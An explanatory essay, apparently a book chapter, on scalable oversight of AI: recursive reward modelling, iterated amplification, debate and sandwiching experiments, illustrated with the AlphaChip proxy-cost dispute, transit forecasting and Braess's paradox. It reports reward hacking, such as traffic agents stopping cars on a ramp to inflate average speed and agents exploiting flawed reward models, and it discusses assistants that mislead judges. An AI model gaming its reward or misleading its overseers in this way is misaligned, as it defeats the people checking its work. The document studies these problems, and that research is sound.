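These figures are pessimistic because they leave out the chance of catching a mistake. Suppose the user gives each of the 30 jobs to three agents and takes the majority answer. If the three err independently, the majority is wrong 0.7 percent of the time, and the whole verdict is sound about 80 percent of the time. This takes 90 agents instead of 30.

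The tree is even more reliable if the reports overlap enough for one to expose a mistake in another. Suppose the user and each of the five upper helpers can reach the right conclusion as long as at least four of the five reports they receive are correct. With the original 30 helpers, each still right 95 percent of the time, the verdict is then correct about 96 percent of the time. If mistakes aren't caught on the way up, the same helpers can produce a very unreliable verdict.

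However, splitting the evaluation by criterion reduces this kind of overlap. If one helper reports on heat and another on speed, an accurate speed report won't help correct a wrong heat report. To catch the error, someone has to evaluate the heat a second time.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate or training can dampen them. They suggest using groups of agents for the same job, as in the voting example, and training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. They argue that if errors stay within bounds and each round of reward modelling produces an aligned agent, one can prove that the whole hierarchy is aligned by induction, the way mathematicians prove a statement about all natural numbers, but both conditions are very uncertain.

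Voting helps much less when agents make the same errors. Three copies of one model, trained on the same data, may all misjudge the same unusual cooling system. If they always err together, asking three is no better than asking one, and the verdict is again sound 21 percent of the time. Leike and colleagues expect that the agents might share parts of their networks or even be copies of the same agent, so shared errors are quite likely in practice.

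Shared errors do not always lower the chance of a sound verdict. If all 30 helpers failed on exactly the same 5 percent of designs, the verdict would be sound for the other 95 percent. But when the helpers were wrong, no report would contradict another, so the user would have no warning.

Training also makes wrong approvals more likely, because the chip designer is rewarded for any design that gets a good verdict. If the tree wrongly approves 5 percent of bad designs and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 100 different bad designs has a 99.4 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Reinforcement learning then makes designs like that one more common. The agent in the Atari game Hero exploited a flaw in a single reward model, and a chip designer could do the same to the model that predicts the tree's verdict. An error rate measured on ordinary designs is therefore a poor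 guide to how often the tree will be wrong about designs that training has selected for its approval.

### Whether anyone has tested the full method

In 2019, Leike described recursive reward modelling as "only in the idea stage". Finding a good experiment was hard because the task had to be too difficult for people to evaluate without helpers, yet easy enough for the agents of the time to learn.

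One way around this is to handicap the judge. Leike's example was chess, with everyone pretending that no program can recognise checkmate. An amateur who knows little more than the rules may struggle to tell at a glance whether a position is checkmate. A helper agent could make this much easier by colouring the squares under attack.

Leike was not very enthusiastic about this experiment. It would show how well an agent learns when some of its feedback is wrong, but researchers could study that without building the recursion. Before building a tree, they also needed to know whether a single layer of reward modelling worked well enough, because stacking layers would be pointless if it did not.

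Researchers have since tested parts of the method, mostly with a single level of help, where one model helps a person judge another model's work. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a tree of evaluators several levels deep and uses it to train an agent on a task that people could not judge, so the arithmetic above remains hypothetical.

### How engineers judge real chips

A modern chip contains billions of transistors, so chip engineers already have to judge designs that no one person can take in. Like the user in Leike's example, they split the evaluation into criteria. For most of these, they use conventional programs to help them rather than agents that have to be trained.

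Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, use a typical sequence of such programs. One program turns a description of what the chip should do into a list of logic gates and connections. Others place the gates on the chip, lay out the power supply, distribute the clock signal that synchronizes the circuits, and route the wires. The engineers can then see the total wire length, the area, the power consumption, the number of broken manufacturing rules and whether signals arrive on time.

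A program can check a chip's timing, but an engineer can't do so by eye because the design has millions of signal paths. Each signal has to reach its destination before the next tick of the clock. The program calculates the delay along every path, then reports how late the latest signal is (the worst negative slack) and how late all the late signals are combined (the total negative slack).

Simulation is much weaker at showing that a chip always computes the right answer. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸. At a billion pairs per second, testing them all would take more than 10²² years. In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor found that it got certain divisions slightly wrong because a table built into the chip was missing a few entries. Few divisions used those entries, so Intel's tests missed the error before the chip went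 on sale.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a circuit meets its written specification for all inputs, but the proof cannot reveal that the specification left out something the user wanted. Engineers also miss errors, despite strong incentives to find them and tools developed over decades. Industry surveys regularly find that most new designs need at least one more manufacturing run after the first, often because of errors in the logic.

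Measuring a finished chip settles some questions that simulation leaves open, such as how fast that chip runs and how hot it gets under a given load. The measurements do not show how the chip will behave after ten years of use, or on inputs nobody has tried. A speed test also would not reveal a circuit that does nothing until it receives one particular sequence of bits. Such a circuit would matter a lot if people had reason to distrust the designer.

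Researchers have used neural networks to design radio circuits with metal patterns that look almost random. Engineers cannot explain why these circuits work, but they can send in a signal and measure what comes out at each frequency. If a circuit only has to amplify signals in a certain band, a user can learn most of what they want to know from these measurements. A processor that runs arbitrary software is harder to test this way because it can fail in far more ways.

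The chip is therefore an easier case than it first appears. Many branches of Leike's tree would end in a calculation or a measurement, which can be more reliable than a person's opinion. But people can still disagree about which measurements matter, as they have in a long dispute over a real chip-designing agent.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip is a reinforcement learning system from Google that decides where to put a chip's macros, which are large components such as blocks of memory. Placing macros is only one step of chip design, so the task is much smaller than that of Leike's imagined agent, but it is still hard. The open-source designs that Cheng and colleagues use as tests contain 133 to 324 macros and up to 2.7 million smaller components.

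The agent places the macros one at a time on a grid. Another program then arranges the smaller components around them in clusters, and the agent gets a single reward for the finished layout. Running the full sequence of tools on every attempt would take too long, so the reward comes from a proxy:

proxy cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Each term is a rough estimate on its own scale, and lower values are better. The weights are those Cheng and colleagues used. Density measures how tightly components are packed, and congestion measures how many wires need the same space. The formula does not include timing or power, though shorter wires generally help with both.

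In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google's researchers reported that their method, AlphaChip, took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all key metrics. The paper's own results were a little more mixed. The latest signal was less late in AlphaChip's layout than in the engineers' on all five test designs, but AlphaChip's total negative slack was larger on three of them. For those three designs, which layout was better depended on the measure of timing used.

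Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined two critical evaluations and concluded that Google's method was slower than its competitors and produced worse results than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps every change that improves it. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts changes that make the layout worse, many at first and fewer over time.

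In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) rejected both evaluations, an unpublished study from inside Google and an earlier version of the work by Cheng and colleagues. A Google committee had declined to publish the internal study because its experiments did not support its conclusions. Goldie and her coauthors also complained that Igor Markov had not disclosed that he was an author of that study or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing chip-design tools.

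They objected mostly to how the other evaluation had trained AlphaChip. It had skipped pre-training, in which the agent practises on other chip designs. They compared this to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. They also objected that the evaluation had used 26 processes to collect experience where the *Nature* paper used 512, stopped some of the training too early, and tested on older 45- and 12-nanometre chip technology.

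These were reasonable objections, and the updated study by Cheng and colleagues addresses most of them. The researchers started from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, used 256 collecting processes, doubled the recommended length of training and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. On the one public test design from Google, their AlphaChip runs achieved a better proxy cost than Google's own published run, which suggests they were operating it correctly. Simulated annealing achieved an even better proxy cost on that design.

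Across nine other tests, annealing beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on wire length in seven and on proxy cost in six, while AlphaChip had better total timing in six. On the larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases. AlphaChip also used far more computing power. For one version of a four-core processor called BlackParrot, it needed about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than 3 for a commercial tool.

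The results for that version of BlackParrot in 45-nanometre technology also show what can go wrong with a proxy. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (metres) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 |
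| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce, an academic tool | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 |

The layout with the best proxy cost had the worst timing, and the one with the worst proxy cost had the best. The mismatch was less extreme in some of the other designs. In the 7-nanometre version of BlackParrot, annealing again had the best proxy cost but came third out of six on timing. AlphaChip's layout had a better proxy cost than the human expert's, but its signals were about four times as late in total.

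Cheng and colleagues also measured how well the proxy predicts final quality. They took 30 AlphaChip layouts of another design, all with a low proxy cost, through the full sequence of tools. The rank correlation between proxy cost and total negative slack was only 0.09, where 1 means the two always agree and 0 means they are unrelated. In a random pair of these layouts, the one with the better proxy cost would also have the better timing about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For wire length, the figure would be about 70 percent.

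Goldie and colleagues had already replied to a similar result from the earlier study. They pointed out that the correlations were mostly positive, that the study covered a single old design, and that it left out layouts with a high proxy cost without explanation. They added that machine learning often relies on weak proxies. Language models, for example, learn by predicting the next word, which is also a noisy signal.

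Leaving out the bad layouts probably does make the correlation look weaker, because a proxy can usually tell a terrible layout from a decent one. But the proxy most needs to be accurate among decent layouts, because the agent chooses among those late in training. The comparison with language models is also not very convincing. Much of the noise averages out when a language model learns from an enormous number of guesses, but a placement tool keeps only the layout with the best score, which tends to be one whose score overstates its quality.

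Goldie and colleagues describe Google's best evidence, a blind trial in May 2020. For each of 20 blocks of Google's own AI chips, the TPUs, the engineer responsible ranked anonymous layouts from AlphaChip, human experts and two commercial tools, using only the final quality measurements. A panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings before anyone revealed which method had made each layout. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did.

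This was a good way to judge a chip, because the engineers did not rely on the proxy or have to understand why a component was placed where it was. But nobody outside Google can check the result, because the designs are secret and the licences for the commercial tools forbid public comparisons.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls AlphaChip's layouts "superhuman" and reports that Google used them in three generations of its TPU, with 10 in the first, 15 in the second and 25 in the third. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would not damage a multibillion-dollar project to support a research paper, and say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after the layouts had beaten those of human experts on the metrics. This is good evidence that the layouts are fit for use, but weaker evidence that they are better than what another method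 would have produced, since that depends on what Google compared them with.

Both sides could be right about the designs they tested. Google pre-trained its model on 20 TPU blocks, so the model may do well on new TPU blocks and worse on public designs that look different. On BlackParrot, pre-training did improve both proxy cost and wire length, though the human expert's layouts still needed less wire. Publicly running all the methods on the same modern designs would settle the question. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results but did not get them. According to Cheng and colleagues, the data and code behind the *Nature* paper were still not fully available in November 2025.

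The journals have not resolved the dispute either. *Nature* investigated the paper and in September 2024 published an addendum with more details about the method, which Goldie and colleagues regard as vindication. Andrew Kahng, who co-wrote the critical study, had welcomed the original paper in a *Nature* commentary, which he retracted in 2023. By 2026, the publisher of Markov's critique had added a notice about an investigation into whether the article had made proper disclosures. Nearly everyone involved has a stake in the outcome, including Kahng, who helped create RePlAce, one of the tools Google claimed to have beaten.

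Other researchers have kept the technique and tried to improve its reward. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) describes successors to AlphaChip that account for how the wires and smaller components turn out, or that reward regular arrangements. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that a good layout also depends on factors such as power delivery, electrical behaviour and the empty space around each macro, and argues for learning a reward model from experts' layouts. Such a model might pick up criteria that experts apply without writing them down, but it could not learn about a flaw that the experts had missed.

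## A transit system whose effects take years to appear

Christiano and colleagues use the design of a transit system as an example of a task that no person can perform or judge well. A city that builds a metro line waits years for the first passenger, and longer to learn whether the line was a good idea. In their example, an AI system could learn to compare two designs by imitating people's opinions, but those opinions may be far from the best available. It could instead learn from how real systems turn out, but each result would take ten years to arrive.

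The simulated robot that learned a backflip needed about 900 comparisons. If 100 cities each built a transit system, reported back after ten years and then built another, collecting 900 results would take 90 years.

The effects are also spread over many people. A design might save 300,000 commuters two minutes a day but eliminate the only bus to the hospital for 2,000 others. Each resident sees only a small part of this, and a planner who measures every effect still has to decide how to weigh the saved minutes against the lost bus.

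People also change their behaviour in response to what the city builds. They move house, sell the car, or start driving on a road that emptied when their neighbours took the train. Someone who judges a map of the new system by picturing today's travellers using it is relying on travel patterns that will change once the system opens.

### A free road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed how badly such a judgement can go wrong. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, going through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes.

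The drivers split evenly, because if one route were faster, people would switch to it. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so every trip takes 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to travel. The first driver to use it goes from Start to A to B to End in about 40 minutes, nearly 25 minutes less than before. The table shows what happens as more drivers follow, if the rest stay evenly split between the old routes.

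| Drivers using the link | Trip using the link (minutes) | Trip by an old route (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

The link is faster than the old routes in every row, so drivers keep switching until all 4,000 use it. Every trip then takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route alone would need 85, but all the drivers would be better off if the city closed the link.

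An early evaluation would have missed this, because with 500 users the link cuts their trips by 20 minutes and slightly lowers the citywide average. Even a planner who could assign every driver a route would send only those 500 over the link, for an average saving of about 19 seconds. The paradox arises only when drivers choose their routes independently (Nagurney, 2020).

The example uses convenient numbers, but whenever travel times rise linearly with traffic, a new link can increase total travel time by at most a third. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway, and congestion in part of Manhattan fell when New York closed 42nd Street for a day in 1990. These cases suggest that the effect occurs in real cities, but they aren't conclusive, because some people stop making a trip when a road closes.

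### How far forecasts miss

Planners cannot wait ten years for an answer, so they rely on forecasts, which are often inaccurate. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 projects in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998. The rail forecasts were on average 106 percent too high, so the trains carried about half the expected passengers. That average excludes two German projects with unusual results, and including them lowers it to 65 percent. Bangkok built its Skytrain for 2.5 times the traffic it got, which left the platforms too long for the trains.

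Half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20 percent and a quarter by more than 40 percent, but they were about as likely to be too low as too high, which one would expect from honest forecasters facing an uncertain future. More than nine in ten rail forecasts, however, were too high. Flyvbjerg and colleagues doubt that uncertainty can explain this imbalance, and suggest that promoters learned that optimistic forecasts get projects approved.

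If so, this is an example of Goodhart's law, because a ridership forecast that decides who gets funding becomes a target. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* argues that American transit forecasts became more accurate once federal funding depended on them less.

The forecasts did become more accurate. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 164 large American transit projects in *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?* On average, ridership fell about 52 percent short of forecasts made before 2000 and about 22 percent short of later ones. They attribute the improvement to new analysis and evaluation tools that came with a federal grant programme. That explanation is compatible with the one about weaker incentives, and the averages alone cannot show how much each contributed.

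Road forecasts look more accurate in a larger sample. *How reliable are traffic forecasts?* (McCahill, 2019) describes a study of 1,291 road projects in which the average error was about 17 percent, down from about 28 percent in the 1990s. In 95 percent of cases, the error was less than half a lane of traffic, which is usually accurate enough for deciding how many lanes to build.

Some errors came from assumptions that had stopped being true. Car traffic in Denmark fell during the oil crises of the 1970s, and forecasters adjusted their models as though the fall would last. When traffic boomed again in the 1980s, the average error of Danish road forecasts rose from 3 to 55 percent. Similarly, Hoque and colleagues found that an unexpected decline in American transit ridership, which began in 2012 partly because of ride-hailing services, offset some of the improvement in forecasting.

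A long delay also makes it hard to learn from an inaccurate forecast. The sponsors of new rail lines in Charlotte and Seattle reported ridership about 30 percent below prediction and blamed optimistic assumptions in their travel models, according to InTransition's *Pandemic Complicates Assessing Ridership Predictions*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, reviewed these and six other projects. GAO's *Capital Investment Grants Program* (2023) notes that the pandemic complicates assessments of ridership forecasts. If a line opened shortly before 2020 and its trains are half empty, the forecast may have been bad, or reasonable for a world without a pandemic.

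Flyvbjerg and colleagues counted passengers in a project's first year, which is easy to do. But even a perfect ridership forecast would leave planners mostly unsure whether the line was worth building, because that depends on what the city would have been like without the line, which nobody can observe.

### Cars that raised the average speed by stopping

Planners could have an agent optimize something they can measure today, such as traffic speed, as a proxy for what they want. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested such a proxy in a traffic simulator. Cars programmed to drive like people travelled along a highway, while an agent controlled the acceleration of self-driving cars joining from a ramp. The agent was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars, as a proxy for the intended goal of keeping people's average commute short.

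Average speed and average commute time sound interchangeable, and agents with small neural networks treated them that way. They merged onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging cars, so the average speed went up. But the average commute got much longer, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

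An invented example shows how average speed can improve while average travel time gets worse. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp. If the 2 merge, the highway cars travel at 20 metres per second and the merging cars at 15, for an average of 19.5. If the 2 stop, the others speed up to 25, and the average rises to 22.5. Over one kilometre, the average trip takes about 52 seconds if the cars merge. If they instead wait for ten minutes and then drive at the same speed as the rest, the average trip takes 100 seconds. However long a stopped car waits, it can lower the average speed only by a limited amount, but the wait keeps adding to the average travel time.

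Stopping was always the better strategy under the proxy, but the smaller agents didn't find it. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of a hundred or more, and as the networks grew, the agents switched abruptly from merging to stopping. They call this kind of sudden change a phase transition. Someone who had tested a series of small agents and extended the trend would have had little warning of it.

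They built nine flawed proxies in total, across traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. In five of them, more capable agents did worse on the true goal, and in four of those the drop was sudden. One of the flawed traffic proxies measured speed only near the merge. A real city could make the same mistake by monitoring only its highways and pushing congestion onto local streets.

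In the other four, greater capability did not cause this harm. In the Atari game, for example, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Better agents survived longer and so passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true score. A flawed proxy can therefore work well for a long time, but a high correlation with the goal does not guarantee that it will keep working. Most of the proxies that agents exploited were positively correlated with the true reward. Speed in the merging task was the only proxy with a negative correlation.

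Pan and colleagues also tried to catch bad agents without using the true reward. They compared each new agent's choices with those of an agent that people had already checked, in the same situations, and flagged large differences. On the merging task, their three detectors ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one 53, 55 and 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The detector that scored 71 percent did worse than the other two on some other tasks.

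The simulator could report every commute, so the researchers knew that the cars on the ramp were stuck. In a real city, complaints would soon reveal a blocked ramp. But an agent that planned the whole network could do harm that took a decade to show up in anyone's commute.

### How iterated amplification works

Christiano and colleagues propose to train on the verdict of a well-organised team instead of a proxy or a distant outcome. They write *H* for the person, *X* for the model, and Amplifyᴴ(*X*) for the person working with several copies of the model. Training goes like this:

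1. The person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone, such as which of two transit designs is better.
2. The person asks a smaller question that would help, such as which design costs less, and a copy of the model answers it. The person can use that answer in choosing the next question.
3. After a fixed number of smaller questions, the person combines the answers into an answer to the original one.
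4. The model trains to give the combined answer directly, without going through the parts.
5. The improved model answers the smaller questions in the next round, so the person can put together better answers than before.

At the start, the model answers at random and is no help. The person can still answer the easiest questions alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. With the model's help, the person can then answer questions that break down into easy ones, and the model learns those answers too. The person and model together always stay a little ahead of the model alone, so the model has something to learn.

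If the person always asks three smaller questions and the model learns each round perfectly, then after ten rounds the model matches a team that breaks a question down through ten levels, with 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) questions at the lowest. Nobody has to assemble that team, because each round splits questions only once.

Asking a person about every practice question would still take too long, so a second model learns to predict which questions the person would ask and how they would combine the answers. This model replaces the person for most of the training.

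Christiano and colleagues split the comparison of transit designs into usefulness, cost and possible risks, and then split those again. To judge usefulness, someone might ask which groups of passengers each design serves badly and how many people are likely to use it. To forecast usage, they might look at current travel, correct for errors in the counts and extrapolate the trend. To estimate costs, they might look up similar projects.

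The person combining the answers has to make value judgements about how much a cheaper system next year is worth compared with lower maintenance in 20 years, and which risks are acceptable. The model is supposed to learn these values from how the person combines the answers, without a written reward function, while it also learns to answer well. Here the model learns to reproduce the team's answer, whereas in recursive reward modelling, helpers assist the user in rating another agent's work.

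OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states that its method assumes a person can identify clear smaller parts of a given piece of the task and can do very small pieces alone. In the example of defending a computer network, a very small piece might be deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

### Five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five problems that a short program can solve, while pretending not to have the program. In one of them, the model receives a list that gives the next item for each of 64 items, with no two items leading to the same one. The model has to find which item is reached after a certain number of hops from a starting item.

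To find the item 37 hops from a starting item, you can ask for the item 18 hops away, then for the item 18 hops from there, and look up one more hop in the list. Questions about two or three hops need only lookups, so the model learns those first. It can then help with four to seven hops, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and 32 to 63.

The other tasks were to find the shortest path through a network, find the label attached to a group of connected points, work out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables, and add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern.

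For comparison, the researchers used ordinary supervised learning to train models on the same questions with the correct answers supplied. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. The goal was to match supervised learning, because amplification is meant for cases where nobody has the correct answers.

Amplification also needed far less outside help. It took between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question and combine the results, depending on the task, whereas supervised learning took tens of millions of correct answers. Splitting a question is often much simpler than answering it, and the researchers expect this to hold for realistic tasks too.

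No person took part, however. A short program written by the researchers split every question, always correctly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments therefore do not show whether people can break down interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they would do it. The lookups at the bottom were also always right, whereas a passenger count or a cost estimate can be wrong.

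The researchers list other simplifications. A program could check the answers to all five tasks, so they knew whether training had worked, but the method is meant for tasks without such a check. The model learned by imitating the team's answers, but the researchers expect many important uses to need a reward function learned from the team. The practice questions already included every kind of smaller question that would come up. For a transit system, someone would have to collect those questions, on topics from bus timetables to interest rates.

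### Summaries of whole novels

Three years later, OpenAI tried a related method with real people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. People can judge a summary of a novel, but the project's raters took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary. Judging a whole book's summary took over 50 times as long as judging a single piece of the task.

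A program cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words. The model summarised each passage, with summaries of earlier passages as background. The program then joined the summaries in groups of about ten, and the model summarised each group. Two more rounds usually produced a single summary of the whole book.

People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its attempts. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the summarizer with reinforcement learning. At every level, raters judged a summary only against the text the model had been given. At the upper levels, that text was a set of summaries, so a person could judge the last step in a few minutes without reading the book.

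The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. On average, the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones, but more than 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15 percent got a 5, scores that some human summaries also got.

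The summaries were still better than those of a model of the same size that had only imitated the example summaries. Feedback from people who had not read the books therefore improved the summaries, as judged by people who had. This is evidence for the approach on a much more natural task than counting hops through a list.

Summaries of whole books were rated lower than the output of any separate step, as one would expect if mistakes accumulate from one step to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A rater one level up would see the proposal in the text being summarised and would have good reason to approve a summary that mentioned it.

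Wu and colleagues considered letting raters go back to the original book when the summaries looked confusing. They decided against it because their models could process only about 1,500 words at a time, and because it would have made the raters' work harder. Raters who had the whole tree of summaries could at least have traced a suspicious claim back to the passage it came from.

Readers complained most often that the model mixed up characters. *In an Instant* is a novel narrated by a girl who has died in a crash, but the model's summary states incorrectly that her best friend Mo died instead, and then describes Mo noticing someone at a wedding. Readers gave it a 2. Other summaries read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* didn't mention that he became president.

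More training on the upper levels did not fix this. A model trained only on the first section of each book, and on combining that section's summaries, did about as well as one trained on the whole process. When the researchers trained the largest model further on the whole process, it got noticeably worse. They could not explain why, or rule out a bug. One possible cause is that the feedback got noisier at the upper levels, because raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

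### Tasks that may not split

Wu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own method. Splitting a task assumes that people can do the parts separately. In a detective novel, a broken watch in chapter two may matter only because of what someone admits in chapter thirty, and nothing in chapter two shows that its summary should mention the watch. A book's main theme may be a growing resentment between two sisters, built up through dozens of small remarks. If each remark is too minor for a chapter summary, the resentment will be missing from the summary of the book.

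Transit networks have the same problem. Suppose one helper reports that Braess's new link takes no time to drive, another that it costs nothing, and a third that thousands of drivers would use it. All three reports are correct, but the link still makes every trip 15 minutes longer. To discover this, someone has to work out how drivers across the whole network would change their routes.

A person can include a question like that. When OpenAI splits the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers and attacks on the routers, it adds a third part about how the two might interact. But the number of possible interactions grows quickly as parts are added. A city considering 20 changes to its roads has 190 pairs to check and more than a million combinations. Planners avoid splitting that question by simulating the whole network at once, although the simulation's accuracy depends on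 its assumptions about how people travel.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the split does not have to be efficient, because the model can learn even if ten copies of it working together do only 10 percent better than one. The copies can work one after another, so a later question can depend on an earlier answer. After training, the model no longer splits the question, and it may learn to treat the problem as a whole.

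That last point is weak because the model learns from the team's answers. If the team misses the broken watch because the work was split up, its summary leaves the watch out, and the model learns to leave it out too. A better reply is that the team can work in sequence, so someone who has learned who the murderer is can send the copies back to look for clues.

Wu and colleagues have some evidence for this. They asked 100 questions about books and films, and the ordinary final summaries contained the correct answers to 10 of them. When they gave the model the question at every step of summarising, the number rose to 29.

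This required rereading the whole text for every question, and someone had to know what to ask. A reader who suspects resentment between the sisters can have every chapter searched for it, but the chapter summaries probably won't reveal it to someone who doesn't already suspect it. Wu and colleagues suggest training a model to choose how to split a task, instead of using a fixed program, but they doubt that this would solve every such case. Current language models can take in a whole novel at once, which removes one reason for splitting it up but doesn't help a rater who has no time to read the book.

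Christiano and colleagues also point to human organisations, which often achieve far more than any one member could. They argue that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people, since each copy trains only to answer its question and has no career or budget to protect. Transport planning is a fair test of this argument because planning agencies already divide their work much as Christiano and colleagues propose. The agencies' rail forecasts were still about twice the actual figures. If promoters inflated those forecasts to win funding, copies without that incentive might do better.

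The errors in the Danish road forecasts are harder to blame on incentives, because the forecasters had little to gain from being wrong. They extrapolated a fall in traffic that turned out to be temporary. A thousand copies of a model working from the same figures could easily have made the same mistake. Amplification is meant to produce the answer a very large and careful team would give, and such a team can be wrong about what drivers will do in ten years.

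One branch of the tree could look up how earlier forecasts turned out. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend this approach, called reference class forecasting, in which planners start from the actual results of similar projects. If a new rail line comes with a forecast of 100,000 passengers a day, and past lines attracted 51 percent fewer than predicted, a better first guess is about 49,000. The correction is based on actual passenger counts, so the team can use it to check its own reasoning. The method works best for ordinary rail lines, because cities have built many of them, and offers little guidance on a kind of transit system that nobody has tried.

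## A story the judge has not read

A city has to wait years to learn whether advice about a transit system was any good. Researchers testing an evaluation method need faster results, so they choose questions whose correct answers (the ground truth) they already know. They hide those answers from the judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and count how often the judge answers correctly.

Long stories work well for testing whether a judge can supervise an AI system that knows much more, because an experimenter can show the story to the system and not to the judge. The judge then has to get the answer to a question about the story from a system that may be wrong or trying to mislead. In 2021 Pang and colleagues released QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long, many of them old science fiction stories. People who read the texts carefully answered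 93.5 percent of the questions correctly, but on about half of the questions, most people who had only 45 seconds to skim answered incorrectly.

### Help from one assistant

The simplest kind of help is a conversation. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested this with a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to reach the right answers with help from the model but not from the experts, whose answers are used only to mark the results.

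The participants chatted with a language model that they knew was unreliable. They answered questions from QuALITY, without enough time to read the story, and from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from dozens of subjects. On both tasks, people with the model did substantially better than either people or the model alone, but worse than experts.

The more important comparison is between the judge and the model alone. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who always agrees with it scores 80 percent without checking anything, and so does a judge who checks the answers and catches 10 of the 20 errors but rejects 10 correct answers.

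*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of judges who knew that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The simple kinds of help tested gave the judges no overall advantage. In one study, people who researched a question online became more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work and concluded that the judges had probably benefited from knowing things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

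### Two agents and a judge

A single assistant that argues for a wrong answer has nobody to contradict it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding an opponent. The basic game goes like this:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides which agent said the most useful true things.
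5. The winner's gain equals the loser's loss, so neither agent profits from helping the other.

The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, as the best Go programs do. People don't have time to judge every training debate, so a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example of the game, the judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have been wrong to stop after any of these statements, but the debate continues until one agent has nothing to add that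 would change the judge's mind.

If Alice had replied to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she should have lost, even if Hawaii is the best choice of all, because she had claimed that Alaska was best and switching would mean she could not defend that claim. This rule keeps debates short. The full case for a destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only one path through it. If both agents are strong, the path they choose runs through the weakest points on each side, so the result is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice can't evaluate a professional's moves in Go but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals.

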